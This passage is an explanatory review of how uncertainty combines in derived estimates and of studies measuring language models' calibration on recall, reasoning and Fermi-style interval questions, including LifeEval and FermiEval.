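Multiplying the four low values gives 0.2 million litres, and multiplying the four high values gives 51.2 million, a factor of 16 either way. This range is far too wide if the errors are independent, because they will rarely all be in the same direction. The chance that all four true values lie above their ranges is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. But if the errors are fully correlated, so that someone who guesses one input too low guesses all of them too low by the same factor, a factor of 16 is exactly right.

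The opposite mistake is to give the product the same range as a single input, a factor of 2 in either direction. That interval is half as wide as it should be on the logarithmic scale, so it extends 0.82 standard deviations to each side and contains the true value about 59% of the time.

| Reported range (million litres) | Factor | Coverage if errors are independent | Coverage if errors are fully correlated |
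|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 6.4 | 2 | 59% | 32% |
| 0.8 to 12.8 | 4 | 90% | 59% |
| 0.2 to 51.2 | 16 | 99.9% | 90% |

Because the formula squares the half-widths, the least certain input largely determines the width of the final range. If one input is known only to within a factor of 10 and three others to within a factor of 1.2, the product is known to within a factor of 10.2. In the tennis-ball problem, the range for the force should be almost as wide, as a factor, as the range for the contact time, since most of the other inputs are given or easy to recall. Similarly, looking up the town's exact population would narrow the range for the showers only from a factor of 4 to a factor of 3.3.

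### Where correlated errors come from

Errors are correlated when inputs share a source. JCGM (2008) gives the example of ten resistors of 1,000 ohms each, all calibrated against one standard resistor with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, they total 10,000 ohms. The formula for independent errors gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm, but the correct figure is 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten in the same direction.

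In an estimate, the shared source of error might be one misremembered figure that enters twice, or a general tendency to guess low. Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 between each pair of errors in the shower example would widen the 90% range from a factor of 4 to a factor of 6.8. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that language models' answers to the same question share enough error to limit the benefit of combining them.

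Correlation can also narrow the range. When the derived figure is one input divided by another, *p* is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, so a positive correlation makes the covariance term negative, and errors in the same direction partly cancel. Someone who overestimates both a city's population and its number of cars by half still gets the number of cars per person right.

The simplest way to handle correlated inputs is often to rewrite the formula so that they are no longer correlated. If two inputs depend on the same population figure, the estimator can make population a separate input with its own range and express the other two per person. JCGM recommends the equivalent step for two readings taken with the same thermometer.

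### Exact calculations

A calculated number has no uncertain inputs, so there is no range to widen. The answer is either right or wrong, and an error can be any size. For example, a dropped zero puts the result off by a factor of ten. The natural way to express this uncertainty is as a probability that the answer is right.

If a calculation has ten steps, each 98% reliable, and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. With twenty steps it is 67%. To be 90% sure of a ten-step result, a model would need steps that are about 99% reliable.

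Positively correlated errors make an estimate less certain than the formula for independent errors implies, but they make a long calculation more reliable than the simple product of the steps' accuracies implies. If a model gets many steps wrong when it misreads a problem and otherwise gets them all right, more of its calculations are free of errors. With ten steps that are each 98% accurate, the chance of an error-free calculation is 98% if all the errors fall in the same calculations and 80% if no two errors ever fall in the same one.

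The simple product is even less accurate when the model checks its answer. Suppose the model substitutes its answer back into the original equation, and this test catches 80% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. When the test finds an error, the model redoes the calculation once, with the same 82% reliability. The overall chance of a right answer is then 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.80 × 0.82, or about 94%. If the model tends to repeat its mistake, so that the second attempt succeeds only half the time, the chance is about 89%.

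Models that reason in writing can go back and revise an intermediate value that looks implausible, so a wrong step need not lead to a wrong answer. But they can also change a correct step to a wrong one. Predicting how reliable the answer is therefore requires knowing not only how reliable each step is, but also how often the model catches its errors, repairs them and introduces new ones.

The ranges around many derived figures should allow for both uncertain inputs and arithmetic errors. If the arithmetic behind the shower estimate is 98% reliable, the range of a factor of 4 covers the truth about 88% of the time (0.90 × 0.98), and widening it to a factor of 4.3 restores 90%. If the arithmetic is only 82% reliable, coverage falls to about 74%. Allowing for uncertain inputs alone can't then raise coverage to 90%, because nearly a fifth of the ranges are built around a miscalculated figure.

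### Structural error

The formula itself may be wrong, either because it leaves out a factor or because it calculates a different quantity from the one in the question. In the shower example, someone might remember the flow as 10 gallons a minute and enter it as 10 litres. The estimate is then too low by a factor of 3.8. The range still looks reasonable, but its coverage drops from 90% to about 53%. Wider ranges for the number of residents or the length of a shower would hide this mistake without correcting it.

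Ambiguous definitions also add uncertainty. "The town" could mean the area inside the municipal boundary or the whole built-up area, and "water for showers" might or might not include showers at the local swimming pool. JCGM lists an incomplete definition among the sources of uncertainty, so a person who notices the ambiguity can allow for it. An effect that nobody has recognised still adds to the error but cannot be included in the stated uncertainty. JCGM's measures of uncertainty also "are not intended to account for" blunders in recording or analysing data.

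Large errors in published figures can go unnoticed for years. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked students how many postcards Philadelphia's high schools had sent to a radio station's contest. The answer was 66.5 million. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, admit that the original paper printed 66.5 billion and that later papers cited the figure without questioning it. Metropolitan Philadelphia had nearly 5 million people, so 66.5 billion would have meant about 14,000 handwritten cards per resident.

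Calculating or measuring the same quantity a second way can expose such errors. In an example from JCGM (2020), chemists measured the tin content of a reference solution by two methods. Weighing gave 10.00007 milligrams per gram, with a standard uncertainty of 0.00031. A method based on light emission gave 10.02239, with an uncertainty of 0.00264. The gap is only 0.2% of the value, but it is about eight times the uncertainty of the difference, so at least one method had an error that its stated uncertainty did not include. The guide's statistical model adds an unknown "method effect" to each result, and the gap between the results helps to estimate how large these effects are.

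Estimates can also be checked by comparing two independent routes to the same figure. If each route gives an answer that is good to within a factor of 4, the two answers should agree to within a factor of about 7 in nine cases out of ten. A larger gap suggests a structural error or input ranges that are too narrow. *Shared Item-Level Error* prompts models to use different routes, such as scaling down from a national total or multiplying up from a single person. But two routes that share an input or a mistaken definition can agree closely and both be wrong.

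### When breaking a question into parts helps people

The formula predicts when splitting an estimate helps. If four equally uncertain parts have independent errors, the range for their product is twice as wide, on the logarithmic scale, as the range for each part. Splitting an estimate into four such parts therefore helps only if people know each part more than twice as well as they know the whole. If someone can guess the whole to within a factor of 100, guessing each part to within a factor of 10 brings no improvement. Guessing each part to within a factor of 3 reduces the error to a factor of 9.

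In the first experiments, Armstrong and colleagues asked 151 students either a direct question or the same question in parts, and splitting the question gave worse estimates in only one of 13 comparisons. For American tobacco production, 64% of direct guesses were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of estimates built from parts. For the contest question, which had four inputs, splitting reduced the median error only from a factor of 831 to 148 in one group of students and from 351 to 185 in another. Entrants must have written hundreds of cards each on average, which few people would guess.

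MacGregor and Armstrong then tested ten questions on 280 people. The table gives the typical factor by which individual answers missed the truth.

| Question | Direct | In parts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
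| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Area of the United States | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| World wheat harvest | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |

Splitting improved estimates on five of the six questions with answers in the millions or billions, and worsened them on three of the four with small answers. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly twentyfold gain on the large quantities, but they subtracted one error factor from the other to get it. Dividing the factors gives an average improvement of 4.7 times, which is still large.

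The question on Argentine immigrants shows how splitting can fail. People disagreed about each part as much as about the whole, and their errors in the parts were not independent, so multiplying the parts could only make the estimate worse. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, therefore recommends splitting only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole.

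In nearly all of this work, the experimenters supplied the formula, so participants could not choose a wrong one. Armstrong and colleagues, however, let 11 students break two questions into parts themselves. These students did worse on both questions than 11 others who received a ready-made breakdown, though the groups were too small for the difference to be significant. A language model normally has to find its own formula for a Fermi problem, so the results for people may overstate how well the method would work for models.

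Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, told 30 groups of four to split each question into parts and another 30 to share and combine their first guesses. The groups that split the questions made modestly smaller errors. In another experiment everyone had to split the questions, and people improved on their first guesses much more in groups than alone. The researchers suggest that group members corrected each other's intermediate values, since phrases such as "too much" were more common in groups and were associated with smaller errors. Such corrections are not always improvements. One group, estimating the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk, multiplied 20 floors by 10 steps per floor to get 200. Someone then raised the 10 to 15, and the group settled on 250, which was further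 from the true number, 206.

The evidence is thinner when forecasters multiply the probabilities of several events that must all happen. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, quotes a 2006 review that found little research on the value of splitting forecasts and warned that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole. In one favourable study, *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students gave more accurate probabilities on 32 general-knowledge questions when they worked through a related event, but that task differs from multiplying a long chain of conditions.

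Splitting a question into parts improved calibration much less than it improved accuracy on large quantities. Across MacGregor and Armstrong's ten questions, people who answered directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 10.9% were. People who worked in parts expected 32.6%, and 9.0% were. Overconfidence was 28.0 percentage points in the first group and 23.6 in the second, which was lower because people were less confident, not because more of their answers were close. MacGregor and Armstrong asked how confident people were in the final figure but not in each part, so their data cannot distinguish people who were too sure of the inputs from people who failed to account for how uncertainty accumulates across them.

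## Experiments that test the same models on factual recall and on reasoning

The most direct way to compare calibration on recall and derivation is to give one model both kinds of question and ask how confident it is in each answer. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do this with existing benchmarks. They often find a large difference in calibration, but which kind of question models are better calibrated on varies, and much of the difference reflects how hard the questions are.

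### Confidence before and after solving

Sahil Kale's *Beyond Calibration*, published in October 2026, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 500 problems from a mathematics forum and 400 logic puzzles. Each model first saw only the question and estimated its chance of getting it right, having been told not to start solving it. It then worked through the problem in a chain of thought. Finally, it saw its own answer and estimated the probability that it was correct.

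| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

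Both models had their lowest ECE on trivia, before and after solving. GPT-5.4's ECE on logic puzzles was very high before solving, at 0.483. If all of that is overconfidence, the model solved at most 52% of the puzzles, because confidence can't exceed 100%. Its ECE fell to 0.286 after solving, while Claude's rose from 0.341 to 0.472. Since both ratings concern the same answers, Claude must have become about 13 percentage points more confident on average, even though it got nearly half of the puzzles or more wrong.

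AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was higher on reasoning than on factual recall. GPT-5.4's confidence was better calibrated on trivia, but it was little better than chance at identifying which trivia answers were wrong. When the models gave their confidence after solving the problem, both separated right answers from wrong ones best on mathematics.

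The models could write no more than 450 tokens, which is a problem for the comparison. That limit leaves plenty of room for a trivia answer but could cut off a long derivation, and the paper does not report accuracy separately for each kind of question.

Kale also tested recall of obscure facts, using 201 questions that native Marathi speakers wrote about local news in the Indian state of Maharashtra. The confidence that models gave before answering was less well calibrated on these questions than on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.421 for GPT-5.4 and 0.378 for Claude. Translating the TriviaQA questions into Marathi raised ECE by at most 0.051, so the language itself was not the main cause.

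Two annotators then sorted 200 wrong answers by type of error. Confidence was highest for answers that contained invented facts or misused theorems, averaging 84% before solving and 76% after, and lowest for answers with reasoning errors. So although these models were better calibrated on ordinary trivia than on mathematics or logic, their most confident mistakes were mostly errors of recall.

### Reasoning models and ordinary ones

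Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six of these models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same four families, each with about 32 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions from each of two recall benchmarks, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and from the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two difficult multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Each model reasoned about the question and then about its own confidence, and chose one of ten labelled ranges, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

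The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, including all of those on recall. For example, Qwen2.5-32B and a reasoning model built on it, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, both answered about 72% of TriviaQA questions correctly, but the ECE was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.042 for the reasoning model. When the researchers deleted the rejected alternatives from the reasoning model's chains of thought, its ECE rose to 0.161. Considering other answers therefore seems to improve a model's calibration on recall, even when it does not improve accuracy.

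*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two models and got the opposite result on recall. Its recall benchmarks were SimpleQA and FreshQA, on which the models did much worse than on TriviaQA. Its reasoning benchmarks included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The table gives ECE.

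| Questions | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.570 | 0.136 |
| GPQA | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.354 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.515 | 0.324 |
| FreshQA | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.356 | 0.299 |

The reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 66% on AIME, compared with 10% for the ordinary model, and its ECE was two thirds lower. On the recall questions, its accuracy was almost the same and its ECE was higher. The reasoning model declined to answer only 76 recall questions, while the ordinary model declined 2,492. Zeng and colleagues measured calibration only on attempted questions, so the reasoning model's ECE includes many questions that the ordinary model skipped. This doesn't fully explain the higher ECE, because the reasoning model's ECE was also higher on the questions both models attempted (0.640 against 0.591).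 DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, was better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart on recall as well.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers asked for confidence. Zeng and colleagues had the models write a percentage, while Yoon and colleagues used labelled ranges. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the ranges with a plain number, R1-Distill's advantage over Qwen2.5 nearly vanished. Its ECE was 0.184 on TriviaQA, against 0.195 for Qwen2.5, and 0.380 on NonambigQA, against 0.374. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports very similar trends for instruction-tuned and reasoning models on short factual questions. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects treating stated confidence as a stable property of a model because it varied so much between prompt formats.

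Reasoning for longer can also make a model more confident in a fact it recalls wrongly. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5% compared with low effort. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by more. On questions the models got wrong at every level of effort, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Longer reasoning can't recover an arbitrary fact the model never learned, but it may produce more reasons for the model to believe its guess.

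### The hard-easy effect

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models on five datasets, and all four had higher ECE where their accuracy was lower. The correlation between accuracy and ECE ranged from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for a Gemini model. Five datasets are few for a correlation, but psychologists have known about the same pattern in people since the 1970s. They call it the *hard-easy effect*, the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

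The hard-easy effect arises whenever a model's confidence changes less with difficulty than its accuracy does. Suppose a model's accuracy is 40% on one set of questions and 95% on another, while its average confidence rises only from 60% to 80%. It is then overconfident by 20 points on the first set and underconfident by 15 on the second. If the hard set consists of logic puzzles and the easy set of trivia, the model will look worse calibrated on reasoning, even if the difference is due entirely to difficulty.

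In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found this effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The question sets included true-or-false trivia from the BoolQ benchmark and logic problems from the American law school admission test.

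| Model | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: confidence | Trivia: ECE | Logic: accuracy | Logic: confidence | Logic: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 93% | 0.08 | 36% | 86% | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 92% | 0.08 | 45% | 71% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 99% | 0.15 | 97% | 98% | 0.01 |
| o3 | 86% | 83% | 0.04 | 97% | 82% | 0.15 |

GPT-4o was much better calibrated on recall than on reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern on the same questions, so testing only one of them would have been misleading. o3 was about equally confident on both sets, which made it nearly calibrated on trivia but underconfident on logic. The logic set had only 86 usable questions, of which Gemini and o3 each missed three, but the contrast with GPT-4o is far too large to be chance.

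### LifeEval

Trivia and logic differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that varies the difficulty of a question and little else. The model is given a person's sex and current age, and estimates their age at death. It also gives the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower range makes the question harder.

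The researchers did not need to wait for anyone to die, because the life tables of the US Social Security Administration give the right probability for any guess. For a guessed age *k* and a radius *r* it is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where *Sᵢ* is the chance that a person of that sex, having reached the stated age, lives to age *i*, and *qᵢ* is the chance that someone who has reached age *i* dies at that age. The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average.

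With a radius of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a radius of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and their guesses had a 92.0% chance of being right. The models lowered their confidence on harder questions, but not by nearly enough.

LifeEval also separates calibration from accuracy unusually well. Ten of the 11 models had average scores between 53.0% and 54.5%, yet their ECEs ranged from 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.267 for Claude Haiku 3. Claude Haiku 3 barely changed its confidence when the radius changed. The average ECE was 0.037 for the five reasoning models and 0.150 for the six others. Across questions, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

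Some of the models may have remembered the life tables instead of estimating. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found strong signs of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 and in half of o3's. The hard-easy effect still appeared in answers without any such signs. Good calibration also didn't require remembering the tables, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed almost no sign of doing so and had an ECE of 0.040.

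LifeEval is less informative about estimated numbers, such as the answer to a Fermi problem. Even a model with perfect recall of the mortality tables would often miss, because when a particular person dies depends partly on chance. The number of piano tuners in a city is fixed, so uncertainty about it comes entirely from the model's incomplete knowledge. The radius in a LifeEval question also clearly signals how difficult the question is, but the wording of a Fermi problem doesn't show how good the model's inputs are.

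### Earlier experiments

The first experiments on stated confidence did not include recall questions. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on 21 kinds of arithmetic problem. The training problems were additions and subtractions, and GPT-3's median accuracy across the types was 21%. The researchers then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, where its median accuracy was 65%. GPT-3 was underconfident on these easier questions, but its Brier score of 0.220 was much better than the 0.341 it would have got by always stating the same confidence. On multiplication and division, its score of 0.155 was no better than the 0.153 it would have got that way.

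In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which Michael and colleagues cite among the work suggesting that more sophisticated models might overcome the poor calibration of earlier neural networks. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, found that sophisticated models could still be poorly calibrated. They gave models sentences such as one about a boy drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and checked the probabilities the models assigned to the next word. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the correct value is about 50%. GPT-4o-mini often favoured whichever colour came first in the sentence.

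The good LifeEval results of later reasoning models show that a model can now work out a probability in writing and report it fairly accurately, without the special training that GPT-3 needed. But LifeEval measures stated confidence rather than token probabilities, so these models may still have the marble problem.

### Recall and reasoning at similar accuracy

If difficulty explains most of the gap between recall and reasoning, the gap should shrink when accuracy is the same on both. The results of Yoon and colleagues allow a rough check, because in five cases a model's accuracy on a recall set was within five percentage points of its accuracy on a mathematical set.

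| Model | Recall: accuracy | Recall: ECE | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.8% | 0.129 | 66.9% | 0.094 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.7% | 0.297 | 48.5% | 0.230 |
| GLM-4-32B | 81.4% | 0.084 | 80.2% | 0.067 |
| GLM-4-32B | 64.0% | 0.246 | 60.9% | 0.208 |
| GLM-Z1-32B (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 86.1% | 0.072 |

In the first four cases, the model was slightly better calibrated on mathematics, even though it got slightly fewer of those questions right. In the fifth case, the only one with a reasoning model, the model was worse calibrated on mathematics.

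In Zeng and colleagues' data, models tended to be better calibrated on recall. DeepSeek-V3 got about half the questions right on FreshQA, on GPQA and on a set of logic puzzles, with ECEs of 0.356, 0.354 and 0.389. Qwen2.5-14B got 38% right on both FreshQA and the logic puzzles, but its ECE was 0.436 on FreshQA and 0.540 on the puzzles. The accuracies are less comparable here because the models could decline to answer the recall questions.

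Where accuracy was similar, the ECEs for recall and reasoning differed by about 0.10 or less, and neither was consistently higher. In *Beyond Calibration*, where accuracy was probably far from equal, the ECEs for trivia and logic differed by up to 0.40. Difficulty alone could account for most of a gap that size. Deriving an answer may itself have a modest effect on calibration, but these data can't show whether it does.

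### Other differences between the datasets

Answer format still affects the comparison when accuracy is matched. Yoon and colleagues used open-ended questions for recall but multiple-choice questions for mathematics, which let the model check its result against the options. The ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when their calculated result was among the options, and to choose the nearest option and state 85% when it was not. Someone who asks a model to calculate a loan repayment gives it no options, so multiple-choice tests may make confidence in calculated numbers look more informative than it is in normal use. The difference in format could also explain why mathematics came out ahead in four of the five pairs.

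Memorised test items make the comparison between recall and reasoning even less clear. A competition problem tests recall if its solution was in the training text, as Qwen's completions of unfinished MATH-500 problems showed. Trivia benchmarks have also been public for years, and a model may remember a question and its answer together, which is easier than recalling the fact from an encyclopedia article.

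Many of the reasoning questions also have nothing to do with numbers. The law school problems include working out which students could give their reports on which days. AIME, LifeEval and the arithmetic problems of Lin and colleagues always require a number, but none of them has a counterpart in which the model recalls the same kind of number.

"Reasoning" covers many kinds of task, and one benchmark can dominate the result. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports that a confidence signal appeared later for reasoning than for retrieval, but school word problems from GSM8K accounted for much of the difference. Without GSM8K, the difference shrank to 12.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 25.8). The signal appeared early on the hardest mathematical problems.

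### What a matched experiment would look like

A fair test would ask for the same kind of quantity, such as the combined population of three countries, once where it is published and once where the model has to derive it. The total for Norway, Sweden and Denmark is published as the population of Scandinavia, but the total for Norway, Portugal and Chile has probably never appeared in print, so the model must recall three populations and add them. A third version could supply the three populations, so that the model only has to add them. These versions correspond to recalled, estimated and calculated numbers, and all three can use the same prompt, open answer format and tolerance.

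The experimenter would also have to choose questions so that the models were equally accurate on recalled and derived totals. Totals for well-known regions would be too easy to recall, so the recall questions would need to include obscure regions. The experimenter would have to measure accuracy on a separate set of attempts, because choosing questions by the same answers used to measure calibration would bias the result. With about 450 questions of each kind, the margin of error on a difference in overconfidence would be roughly 6 percentage points. If the models were still more overconfident about the derived totals, a difference in difficulty could not explain it.

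None of the experiments above does all of this, but some other studies use parts of the design. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) has 200 questions, which are private to rule out memorised items and all multiple-choice to rule out differences in format. Fifty involve looking up words and another 50 involve calculations, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding (the answer is 85). However, the benchmark does not equalise accuracy between the categories.

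*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) instead tested models on paired versions of tasks from a graduate economics exam, one with an added red herring and one without, so each task served as its own control. The red herring hurt performance most on tasks that the models had rated as easy. Pairing can isolate one cause of error in this way, but both versions of each task require derivation, so the experiment does not compare derivation with recall.

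Another approach is to vary the number of steps. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tests models on chemistry and other science questions that take up to four linked steps, and has them search for the facts they need. As the number of steps rose, several models, especially GPT-5, became more overconfident that they had enough evidence, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed fairly stable. But questions with more steps are also harder, so the hard-easy effect could produce the same trend.

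*Composition Collapse* (2026) comes closest to a matched design. It first tests whether a model can recall each fact separately, then whether it can answer a question that combines them. Of 181 genuine failures to combine recalled facts, 88 involved putting dates in the wrong order or confusing the limits of a period. Models also sometimes expressed too much doubt. When asked whether the discovery of penicillin or the end of the First World War came first, one replied that it had insufficient evidence, although it could recall both dates. If researchers collected a confidence rating for each date and another for the combined answer, they could directly measure how much a model's confidence rises or falls between recalling numbers and deriving something from them.

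## Interval tests on quantities that models must estimate from memory

A model asked how many litres of water a school uses each week has no answer to recall and too few figures to calculate one. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar et al., 2021) collects 928 such questions, known as Fermi problems, from quizzes, websites and Olympiads, and includes an expert's solution to each, written as a short program. The program for the school question multiplies 7 days by 516 students and 18 litres per student to get 65,016 litres.

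An exact answer scored 1, and an inexact one lost a third of a point for each order of magnitude of error, down to zero. T5, an early language model that the researchers trained on such problems, scored 0.21 when it answered directly and no more than 0.04 when it had to write a program. Answering 1,000 to every question would have scored 0.22. A small network that turned the question straight into a number scored highest, at 0.32, so it was off by about two orders of magnitude on average.

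The accuracy of T5's final answers was a poor guide to the reasoning in its programs. Asked how many people are airborne over Europe at any moment, T5 multiplied 10,000 airborne people by 10 "stations". This calculation makes no sense, but its result, 100,000, was close to the reference answer of 85,090. For the number of jelly beans in a bucket, T5 correctly divided the volume of the bucket by the volume of a bean, but its guesses for the two volumes gave 10 beans instead of about 5,600.

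The reference answers can be rough too. The answer for cigarettes smoked throughout history multiplies 6.9 trillion a year by 157 years, which assumes a constant rate of smoking. The answer for air passengers assigns Europe 6.7% of the world total because Europe covers 6.7% of the Earth.

*LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on 556 of these problems. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.50, and a score of 0.50 means an average error of at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. If such errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, and the model can't distinguish hard questions from easy ones, a calibrated 90% interval has to extend about three orders of magnitude to each side of the estimate. Neither study collected intervals, so neither could show whether the models could estimate the size of their errors.

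### FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues asked models for intervals in FermiEval, a benchmark of Science Olympiad questions whose answers are whole powers of ten. It has 500 questions for testing and another 500 for fitting corrections. The model replies with two whole numbers, *L* and *U*, giving a range from 10ᴸ to 10ᵁ. The prompt specifies how likely the range should be to contain the answer and limits the reply to 256 tokens, which leaves room for only brief reasoning.

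The main test used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a fast version of Grok, which are small, cheap models. Their 99% intervals contained the correct answer only about 65% of the time.

The whole-number format should have raised coverage above the nominal level, not below it. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to 10⁵ and 15% to each neighbouring power. Its 90% range must include all three powers, so it should almost always contain the true value.

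Many of the misses were probably large. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals had an average interval score of 27.9. If they were two orders of magnitude wide on average, the other 25.9 points came from penalties for missing the true value. At 20 points per order of magnitude, that is an average of 1.3 orders across all intervals. Only 37% of the intervals missed, so the average miss would be about 3.5 orders of magnitude. A few extreme answers may explain much of that, because the exponents in the benchmark can run as high as 100.

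### Why coverage hardly rises with the level requested

GPT-4o-mini's 90%, 95% and 99% intervals contained 63%, 59% and 64% of the answers, respectively. With 500 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so asking for more confidence may not have increased coverage.

Epstein and colleagues propose what they call the *perception-tunnel* hypothesis. The model has a full distribution of plausible answers, but on each query it works with only a slice of that distribution and treats the slice as the whole. The slice contains a fixed share β of the total probability, and its position varies at random from one query to the next. A model asked for an interval at level 1 − α then reports the central 1 − α of its slice. If the full distribution is calibrated,

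$$\text{coverage} = \beta\,(1-\alpha)$$

so coverage can never exceed β, whatever level the user requests. With β = 0.65, the formula gives 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, which is close to what GPT-4o-mini did.

Low coverage could also have other explanations. The model might write much the same interval regardless of the probability requested in the prompt. Or it might use the range of a single input as the range for the final figure, which makes the interval half as wide as it should be when there are four equally uncertain inputs.

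| | 50% level | 90% level | 95% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 63% | 59% | 64% |
| Slice with β = 0.65 | 33% | 59% | 62% | 64% |
| Same interval at every level | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Range of one input out of four | 26% | 59% | 67% | 80% |

If models fail to combine the errors of the inputs, that would account for the result at 90% but not the one at 99%. This failure may contribute to the overconfidence, but it can't explain why coverage stays flat. The coverage predicted by the slice hypothesis differs from that predicted by the fixed-interval hypothesis by only a few points at the levels that Epstein and colleagues tested, but by almost 30 points at the 50% level. Testing 50% intervals would therefore be an easy way to refute one of them.

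Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) came closest to that test in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini for intervals at five levels from 60% to 95%, on numeric-answer questions from medical exams, the general benchmark MMLU and FinQA, a set of questions about company reports. On the medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 60.3% at the 95% level and 60.4% at the 60% level, where the slice hypothesis predicts 38%. On MMLU, its coverage was 67% at the 95% level and 69% at the 60% level, where the hypothesis predicts 42%.

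This is strong evidence against the hypothesis but doesn't rule it out, because many of the answers are small whole numbers, such as the number of doses of an oral typhoid vaccine. If the model puts most of its probability on one number, a slice of the distribution may contain only that number, and the interval will then be the same at every confidence level. The theory assumes a continuous spread of possible answers, so a decisive test would need quantities such as weights or distances.

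Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between an interval's length and the requested confidence level. This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage, because the answers to their questions range from single digits to trillions, and those differences in scale could hide any effect of the level on raw length.

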